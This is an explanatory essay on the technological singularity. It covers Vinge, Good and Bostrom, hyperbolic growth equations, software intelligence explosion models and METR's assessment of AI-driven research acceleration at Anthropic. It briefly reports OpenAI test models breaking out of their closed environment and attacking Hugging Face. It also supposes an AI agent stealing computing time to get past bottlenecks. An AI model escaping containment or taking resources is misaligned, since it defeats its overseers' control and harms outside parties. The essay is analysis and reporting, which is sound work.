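# Does the singularity make the future unpredictable, and does the outcome depend on how humanity uses AI?

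## What the singularity is and the two claims made about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence smarter than any human, changes the world so fast or so deeply that existing models of it fail. The word has had this sense since the 1950s. For most of that time, mainly science fiction writers and a small group of computer scientists and philosophers discussed the idea. In 2026, the heads of several large AI companies began to describe the singularity as close or already here.

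People often make two claims about the singularity. The unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after it. The human-choice claim is that people's decisions, not the technology itself, determine the outcome. The two claims are in tension, because people who want to influence the outcome need some idea of what each choice would lead to. Both claims also come in weaker and stronger versions, and it matters which version a speaker means.

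### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving an answer, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. A physical singularity lies inside a black hole, where the equations for the curvature of spacetime no longer make sense, as the newsletter Telling the Future explained in autumn 2026. Physicists take this as a failure of the equations, not as a sign that anything could happen there. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary from which no light escapes, so an outside observer cannot see past it. Writers on the technological singularity borrow both images, using the singularity to suggest that our models fail and the event horizon to suggest that we cannot see what lies beyond.

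The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to history. In a 1958 memorial tribute, his colleague Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The record is a single sentence of Ulam's paraphrase, and it mentions neither thinking machines nor prediction. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* credits von Neumann with the idea of a point past which technology becomes impossible to predict or control, but this attributes later ideas to him.

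In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

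The missed date does not refute the argument, but the argument is weaker than Good's word "unquestionably" suggests. Even if a machine can design a better one, it is unclear how much better the new machine will be and how long the work will take. If each round brings a smaller gain than the last, the process may level off.

The modern usage comes from Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

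His case for a sharp break rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, so it works only as fast as they live and die. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments even faster would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. They would also take over making their own successors, in less and less time.

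Vinge described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Hardware progress would begin to flatten in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up", and would probably remember the period as a golden age and an end of progress.

### What "rules" means

Two of Vinge's phrases have led to the idea that the singularity has rules. He calls the change "a throwing-away of all the human rules", and he describes a point where people must discard their old models and "a new reality rules". In the second phrase, "rules" is a verb, meaning that the new reality is in charge. Telling the Future turns the verb into a noun when it summarizes Vinge as saying that new rules would govern us. This small slip suggests a code that someone could look up, but neither Vinge nor anyone since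 has stated laws of the singularity in the way that physicists state laws of motion.

The "human rules" are best read as the regularities people rely on when they extrapolate, such as that progress moves at the speed of human thought, that skilled work needs skilled people, and that machines are tools. Vinge rejects the last of these for Good's machine, which he says would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. These regularities could fail while others held. Nothing in the essay implies that physics or logic would stop applying, and Vinge himself relies on competition, a very old social regularity, when he argues that the singularity will come.

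He also used "rules" in a third, more practical sense, to mean restrictions that designers might build into a superhuman mind. He doubted that these would last, because he thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, which human competitors would prefer.

### One word, several meanings

Commenting on Vinge in 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three things that people had been calling the singularity. Verticality is an extremely steep rise in the speed of technological development, Superintelligence is the creation of minds far beyond the human level, and Unpredictability is a point past which people cannot foresee what happens. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If technology raced ahead and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen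 a fair amount of what followed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another. He regretted that some writers had made Unpredictability part of the definition, partly because anyone who truly believed in it would have no reason to try to influence the future.

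In his essay, Vinge names the "essence" of the singularity twice, once as superhumanity and once as the intellectual runaway. He treats unpredictability as a consequence of these two.

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, divided views of the singularity into three schools and identified a modest and a strong claim in each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
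|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
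| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. Someone can consistently believe that change accelerates, that smarter minds will make the world strange and that intelligence can be used to create greater intelligence. But the strong versions of these claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099, with smarter-than-human AI arriving somewhere along the way. The Event Horizon school has to reject the forecast because it holds that humans can't predict what smarter minds will do. The Intelligence Explosion school has to reject it because progress would no longer follow the old curve once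 faster minds were doing the work.

Those two schools also disagree with each other. The claim that the loop will reach superintelligence before it hits physical limits is a prediction about the period after smarter-than-human minds appear, and absolute unpredictability rules out such predictions. Someone who predicts a date for the singularity, a runaway afterwards and complete unpredictability beyond it is combining the three strong claims, which cannot all be true. Kurzweil, who made the term popular, stays within one school when he dates human-level machine intelligence to about 2029 and the merging of human and machine intelligence to about 2045.

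According to Yudkowsky, a runaway requires each improvement in intelligence to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to k more, a single initial improvement produces a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. When k is below one, this total is 1/(1 − k), which is two improvements when k is 0.5, ten when k is 0.9, and a hundred when k is 0.99. When k is one or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the loop stops it. Even a strong feedback loop therefore need not produce an explosion. Good's argument does not establish the value of k, which has to be measured.

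### Degrees of unpredictability

The word "unpredictable" also has more than one meaning. The mildest is that nobody can be certain. A coin toss is unpredictable in this sense, even though everyone can put the chance of heads at one half and price a bet on it. Nearly every statement about the future is uncertain in this way, with or without a singularity.

In a stronger sense, the future is unpredictable when people can still give probabilities but have to spread them very widely. Vinge's forecast of the singularity's date was like this, with a window of twenty-five years. A wide forecast is less useful to a planner than a narrow one, but it still rules some things out and makes some preparations more sensible than others.

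In the strongest sense, there are no usable probabilities. People cannot agree on what the possible outcomes are or how likely each one is, which decision theorists call deep uncertainty. Bostrom took Unpredictability to be at least this strong. He read it as saying that knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had", which is a much stronger claim than that people have little of it.

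Vinge's main evidence supports a weaker claim. He reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. These writers have a professional interest in foresight, so their testimony deserves some weight. But a novelist needs a detailed and believable world, and we could know a great deal about a period without knowing enough to set a convincing novel in it.

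Vinge's essay makes many forecasts, including some about the time after the singularity, so he does think some guesses about that time are better than others. Before the singularity, he expects automation of ever higher-level jobs, true technological unemployment and a faster spread of radical ideas. Afterward, he names human extinction as one possibility and expects that machines of roughly human ability would still fill many niches inside larger systems. To guess further, he suggests thinking about "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that differ from ours in kind and not only in speed. He remarks that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

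### How Vinge made both claims

Vinge also makes a narrow form of the human-choice claim. He writes that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to set the initial conditions, so that events unfold in less hostile ways than they otherwise might. But he denies that people can choose whether the singularity happens. If it can happen, he argues, it will, even if every government understands and fears the threat, because a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He also denies that people could keep a superhuman machine safely confined, and at one point he describes the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

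Vinge compares this to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. The comparison fits both claims and shows why they are hard to combine. If a slight push at the top decides where the snow goes, the push matters enormously, but the same sensitivity makes it hard to work out which push to give. He concedes that the right nudge may not be clear.

He hoped that "intelligence amplification", improving human minds through better networks and interfaces, might be safer than free-standing AI because people would take part in the change themselves. By the end of his discussion, he was sure only that such projects deserved consideration and might give people more options. He thought that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one descended from predators. The first well-known statement of the human-choice claim in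 this setting was therefore hesitant, since he believed people would have a chance to influence the outcome but did not know how they should use it.

### Who says what in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity stood at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". This meaning is very different from Vinge's, because an era has no sharp boundary and implies nothing about whether the future can be predicted.

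On 22 July, Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about recent advances in AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). One of those advances was an incident in which OpenAI models being tested broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In a podcast released three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We're now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) interpreted this to mean that AI had become able to improve itself.

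Altman's statements about when the singularity begins are inconsistent. In a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said humanity was in the singularity. But in December, according to VICE's *What Is ‘The Singularity’ and Should You Be Afraid?*, he said on The a16z Show, the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that we are on the "eve of the singularity", which implies it had not yet begun, and that people need to start limiting AI's growth and power. He may have had a stricter threshold in mind in December, or he may use the word loosely to mean that this is a momentous time. Either way, his remarks are poor evidence that any particular threshold has been crossed.

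The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, complained in July in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions and thought that none had been met. AI has not grown beyond human control, he argues, because people can still switch the systems off, and greed is the main reason they do not. He says that people have plainly not merged with machines, and he does not think we have lost the ability to see ahead. He calls the idea that we have built Good's machine "laughable", because by his count AI could do no more than two of the ten expert-level tasks he had listed for a bet.

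That last count is now out of date. The list includes Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and since July an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Telling the Future notes, and an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, as *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports. But the rest of the list covers very different work, such as Oscar-worthy film scripts, and Good's definition requires every intellectual activity. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the same point in Live Science, arguing that strength in coding and mathematical proof, or even in many fields, would not be enough.

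Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, also holds that the singularity has not yet arrived, according to Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот*, a Bulgarian news report. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is harder to place. In March he said that AI had effectively reached human-level general intelligence, as Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, records, and yet he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

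The two camps disagree less than headlines suggest about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Altman's 2025 essay described a "larval version" of it, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. Bostrom sees "first stirrings". Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who calls the singularity talk nonsense, accepts that AI improved mainly by means of AI is "slowly arriving", though he adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has reported that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May. These accounts are consistent with a real feedback loop, but its strength is still disputed.

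A singularity may also be hard to recognise while it is happening. Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing and can never return. Seth expects people to identify a singularity only in hindsight. He distrusts the feeling that the present is special, because from every date on an exponential curve the past looks flat and the future looks steep. At any date, a quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and will be about a thousand times larger again ten years later.

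The human-choice claim has been just as prominent this year, often from the same speakers. In the July podcast, Altman called the present a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He said the choice was between AI authoritarianism and liberty, and promised to put the technology in people's hands and let them use it as they wish. He also predicted that the result would be "hugely positive", but the strong unpredictability claim rules out such forecasts about what follows the singularity. Telling the Future combines the two claims more cautiously. It leaves open whether a singularity is coming, and says that what the world will be like "depends on the choices we make about AI now".

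These sources do not all mean the same choices. Altman's promise in July concerned what users do with AI once they have it. *Telling the Future* refers to how companies and governments develop it. OpenAI was also referring to development on 30 November, when it called for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Vinge's initial conditions also concern development, and he thought they could be set only before the runaway began.

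## Growth equations that reach infinity on a given date

Good described his intelligence explosion in words, but it also has a mathematical form. Some growth equations contain a true singularity, because the quantity they describe reaches infinity on a calculable date. The best-known such date was Friday, 13 November 2026, when the human population was supposed to become infinite. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. The failure matters because researchers now use the same kind of equation for AI that improves AI.

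### From steady growth to infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. The equation is dN/dt = aN, where N is the quantity, dN/dt is the speed at which it grows and a is a constant. At 2% a year, N doubles about every 35 years, however large it already is. It eventually passes any given number, but it is finite on every date.

Suppose instead that the percentage itself rises as N gets bigger:

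dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k greater than zero

The percentage growth rate is now aN^k. To find N at a given time, divide both sides by N^(1+k) and integrate from a starting value N₀ at time zero:

1/N^k = 1/N₀^k − akt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero when

t = 1/(akN₀^k)

At that moment 1/N^k is zero, so N is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. Since aN₀^k is simply the growth rate at the start, the time left is one divided by k times the present growth rate. With k = 1 and growth of 2% a year, infinity is 50 years away. With k = 0.01 it is 5,000 years away. (This is not Yudkowsky's k, whose threshold is one rather than zero.)

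The quantity reaches infinity in a finite time because the doublings get shorter. Each takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before, or half as long when k = 1. In that case, if the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the next 25, and the infinitely many doublings take 200 years in total.

The equation reaches infinity on a finite date only if k is above zero, but any positive value is enough, however small. Nobody could distinguish a very small k from zero using a historical record. With k = 0.01, for example, a growth rate of 2% rises only to about 2.014% when the quantity doubles, a change far too small to detect. Whether a fitted equation has a singularity can therefore depend on a feature of the curve that the data barely constrain.

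### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in Science, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they started by disagreeing with the usual view of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly worsens the others' prospects and the population levels off. People can talk to one another and form coalitions, and in the extreme case all of humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better technology, better living conditions and faster growth.

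To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and the exponent corresponds to a k of about 1.01. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the decimal in 2026.87 points to mid-November, and that the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

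Putting years into the formula gives the middle column below. The real figures are rounded from United Nations and World Bank counts.

| Year | Formula, billions | Real population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The forecast held up well for three decades. For 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion people, slightly below the actual figure of about 5.3 billion. By 2000 it was about 12% too high, and by 2020 more than three times too high. The paper's stated margin of error, 5.5 years either way, is too small to explain the 2020 error, since moving the date 5.5 years later still gives nearly 15 billion. After 13 November 2026 the formula gives no population figure, because it would require raising a negative number to a fractional power.

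By the ordinary standards of curve fitting, von Foerster and colleagues had reason for confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The pattern had survived several technological revolutions, and they expected it to last at least three more generations. Running the curve backwards should have worried them more, because it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They noticed this, treated it as fun, and remarked that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back. The same kind of objection applied to the curve's prediction of an infinite population.

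The forecast was conditional. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it had for two thousand years, and the last part of the paper proposes preventing this with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep births level with deaths. At the time, this meant cutting the average family to just over two children. Birth rates have since fallen across most of the world without any such global mechanism. The forecast described where the trend led, but people could still change the trend, and they did so mostly through decisions about their own families.

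### Why the pattern ended

If N is hyperbolic with k = 1, a graph of 1/N falls in a straight line towards zero. Yakovenko plotted this graph with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the line is straight only from 1700 to 2000. Growth followed slower curves before 1700, so the 1960 paper was wrong to assume a single law for two millennia. Extended forward, the line for 1700 to 2000 still reaches zero in 2030, close to the original date. But the points after 2000 bend away from the line and never reach zero.

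In hyperbolic growth with k = 1, the characteristic growth time, which is one divided by the growth rate, equals the time left before the singularity. Three centuries before that date, for example, it was 300 years. Yakovenko argues that the pattern must break when the growth time becomes shorter than a human life, much as the regular scaling of turbulence breaks down at the small distances where viscosity takes over. In his fit, the growth time never falls below 64 years.

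That argument explains why the curve had to fail and roughly when, but not which change in human behaviour caused it to fail. The constraint is hard to dispute, because by November 2025 the 1960 formula requires the world's population to double in about six months, which is less than the length of a pregnancy.

The population's path after the bend is much less certain. Yakovenko replaces the infinite spike with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to about 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is steep largely because he chose a symmetrical curve, in which population falls as fast as it rose. The United Nations projected in 2024 that population would peak in the 2080s at over ten billion. An earlier proposal by the physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same hyperbola into a permanent plateau. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it puts the fastest growth at the singularity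 date, while growth peaked decades before 2030. But the two formulas look alike on the long approach to that date and differ afterwards. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the approach what will follow, and needs other information, in this case about births, deaths and ages.

Demographers can say a good deal about the population of 2040, since most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. The infinity in the 1960 equation marked a point where that equation stopped describing people. It was no reason to think a better model would also fail there, and it did not make the population of 2027 unknowable.

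The first nuclear reactor shows the same difference between extending a curve and understanding what produces it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in December 1942. Each time they moved the rod out a little, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone extending that record would have expected it to level off again. Fermi had calculated how many neutrons each fission would lead to, and before the last move he announced that the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands how minds improve as well as Fermi understood uranium. So a model that predicts what happens past the break may be possible for AI, but we don't have one as good as Fermi's.

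### The equation for AI that improves AI

The population hyperbola depended on a feedback loop in which more people produced better technology, which supported more people. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth broke this loop because societies stopped turning their gains into more researchers fast enough. AI could restore the loop if money can buy machines that do research, since the number of researchers would no longer depend on births.

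Researchers usually describe the new loop with a single number, r, which is how many times the level of AI software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. The level of software is how much useful work it can get out of a fixed stock of computers. If this level doubles three times while total effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. A low r means good ideas are running out quickly.

If AI does the research, with effort per month proportional to the level of software, the AI researchers do twice as much work per month after each doubling of that level. But the next doubling also takes more work. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, so each one requires 2^(1/r) times the work of the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

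The threshold is r = 1. Above it the doublings shorten and the equation is hyperbolic, with 1 − 1/r in the place of k. Below it they lengthen. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 16 months | 14.5 years | about 53 years |
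| 1.0 | the same | 12 months | 12 months | about 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | about 4.4 years |

With r = 1.5, all the doublings, including the first, take about 58 months in total, and then the equation reaches infinity. With r = 0.7, progress never stops but keeps slowing. Near the threshold, small differences in r change the date a great deal. With r = 1.1, the equation takes more than sixteen years to reach infinity, compared with under five at r = 1.5.

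Like the population formula, this equation fails before its date arrives. At r = 1.5, the twentieth doubling takes four and a half days and the thirtieth less than eleven hours, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Serious users of the equation want to know whether r is above one and how long it stays there, and none of them expects growth to actually reach infinity.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, argued that fully automating AI research could set off such an acceleration, which they called a software intelligence explosion, even if the supply of computers stopped growing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper Davidson worked on, gives rough estimates of its size. It puts the chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year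 at 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten at only about 20%. These are judgements, but they describe a large burst rather than an infinite one, and they show that people who model the explosion do not treat it as a point past which nothing can be estimated.

There is little evidence on r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above one, but the ranges also include values below one, so we can't yet tell from the data whether the top or bottom row of the table applies. The estimates also rely on rough figures for how much research effort went in and how much the software improved.

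Past values of r may also be too high for automated research. In the past, laboratories gained researchers and computers together. If some of the progress came from having more computers for experiments, attributing all of it to research effort overestimates r for a future in which AI multiplies the researchers but the number of computers stays the same.

### Bottlenecks

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, commented on Vinge's essay in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term because nothing works perfectly. For example, adding a resistive term to hyperbolic growth with k = 1 can give dN/dt = aN² − bN³. The second term has little effect while N is small, but as N approaches a/b, the two terms cancel and growth stops. N therefore stays finite for any positive b, however small.

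Benford is right about that, but the argument shows less than it seems to. If a/b is a million times today's level, N follows the old curve most of the way up before the resistance noticeably slows it. A finite limit would hardly reassure people living through a millionfold improvement. How soon the resistance takes effect matters more, and working that out requires looking at what the resistance would consist of.

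In the same discussion of Vinge's essay, the philosopher Max More expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity. He thought change would be rapid, but very clever machines would still have to work through people, companies and institutions that move at their own speed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the tasks get harder, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Smarter designers may therefore need all their extra ability just to keep up the old pace.

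Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of Hanson's worry, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. If designing minds is like this, millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy. His counter-example is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect something like that if the difficulty rose exponentially. He admits that this comparison is heavily oversimplified. It is also rather weak evidence about engineering, because evolution works by blind selection.

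The equation for AI already accounts for Hanson's problem, because a value of r measured from past research reflects how ideas become harder to find. Estimating r at 1.5 and then subtracting something for harder tasks would count that difficulty twice. But r could still fall as software approaches its limits, in which case progress would speed up first and slow down later. This argument doesn't cover slow inputs, which are a separate problem.

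The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have given the best-developed account of how slow tasks limit growth. Their model treats production, including the production of ideas, as a set of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. When some tasks become cheap and fast, the slow ones take up a growing share of total cost, and growth comes to depend on them. Farming is the usual example, since enormous gains in output per farmer have left agriculture a small part of rich economies.

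If half of a job is writing code, and the other half is indispensable and cannot be sped up, even instant, free code can at most double output. This is the strictest case, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it in discussing how much faster AI makes Anthropic's staff.

Real tasks are rarely so rigid, because people can partly replace one input with another. A researcher short of computing power can think harder about which experiment to run, or try the idea on a smaller model first. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to substitute. In the standard formula, if thinking and computing power start with equal weight and only thinking grows without limit, an elasticity of 0.5 lets output at most double. At 0.8 the ceiling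 is 16 times the starting output, and at 0.9 it is 512 times. At one or above there is no ceiling. The bottleneck argument is therefore logically valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on the elasticity, which economists and AI researchers dispute.

As Yudkowsky notes, the uranium in Fermi's pile could not push the absorbing rod back out. An intelligent agent, however, looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down. It might buy more hardware, steal computing time or redesign its experiments. It is therefore risky to assume that today's bottlenecks will remain, though the agent can't remove all of them, since some results take time to arrive no matter how intelligent it is.

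The other reply comes from the economists' own model, in which Aghion and his co-authors find that growth can become explosive if machines take over every task in producing ideas. As long as people do even a small essential part of the work, their speed limits the whole process, and that limit disappears when AI takes over that part too.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the loop has started. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, including test results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October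 2025. METR's staff called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

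METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. For now, AI mostly helps human researchers, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The equation with r instead assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software.

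Anthropic's staff report much larger gains for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, a bottleneck could mean that the company as a whole moves only about twice as fast. This would happen if a little over half of the work went 12 times faster and the rest did not speed up at all.

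A doubled pace could be the early part of a hyperbola, but an ordinary good tool would also produce it. If a laboratory acquires an assistant that doubles its research effort and never improves, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace. To show that r is above one, researchers would need to see better models cause a further acceleration, and then another, beyond what extra staff and computers explain. METR's main estimate compares two periods, so it contains only one change of pace.

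It may also be off in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

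The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. The extrapolation assumes the loop will keep working as AI moves from assisting researchers to replacing them, and one doubling of pace is little evidence that it will. The failure of the 1960 population curve doesn't show that he is wrong, because births and pregnancies limited population growth but don't limit the copying of software.

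METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports a more limited concern. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration under way.

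Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which would be the most direct evidence of how long the acceleration can last. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to verify. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster.

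## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than ours

Even a perfect growth equation for AI would leave out what the improved AI goes on to do. The best-known argument for the unpredictability claim is about this, and it would apply even if superintelligence took a century to arrive. Vinge gave its conclusion in a 1995 interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, where he said that once machines are smarter than any human, "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The event-horizon argument reaches that conclusion in three steps:

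1. To know what a smarter mind will do, a person would have to be at least as smart.
2. Once superintelligence exists, its actions will decide most of what happens in the world.
3. Therefore nobody can know today what the world will be like after that.

In 1998, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, questioned the assumption about power. He wrote that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run everyone else's lives, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. If superintelligent machines left some parts of human life alone, those parts would stay about as predictable as they are now. But a mind far better than ours at science and strategy would probably change a great deal even if it had no interest in ruling. The claim that prediction requires equal intelligence is easier to test, because people already deal with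 minds and machines that outperform them.

### Guessing the move and guessing the winner

Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So a weak player cannot reliably predict the moves of a much stronger one, and the claim that prediction requires equal skill is correct for exact actions.

But the weak player can still predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky examines his belief that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he expects a game between them to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and he would be wrong if it did not.

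Chess players can put a number on that expectation. Their Elo ratings rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

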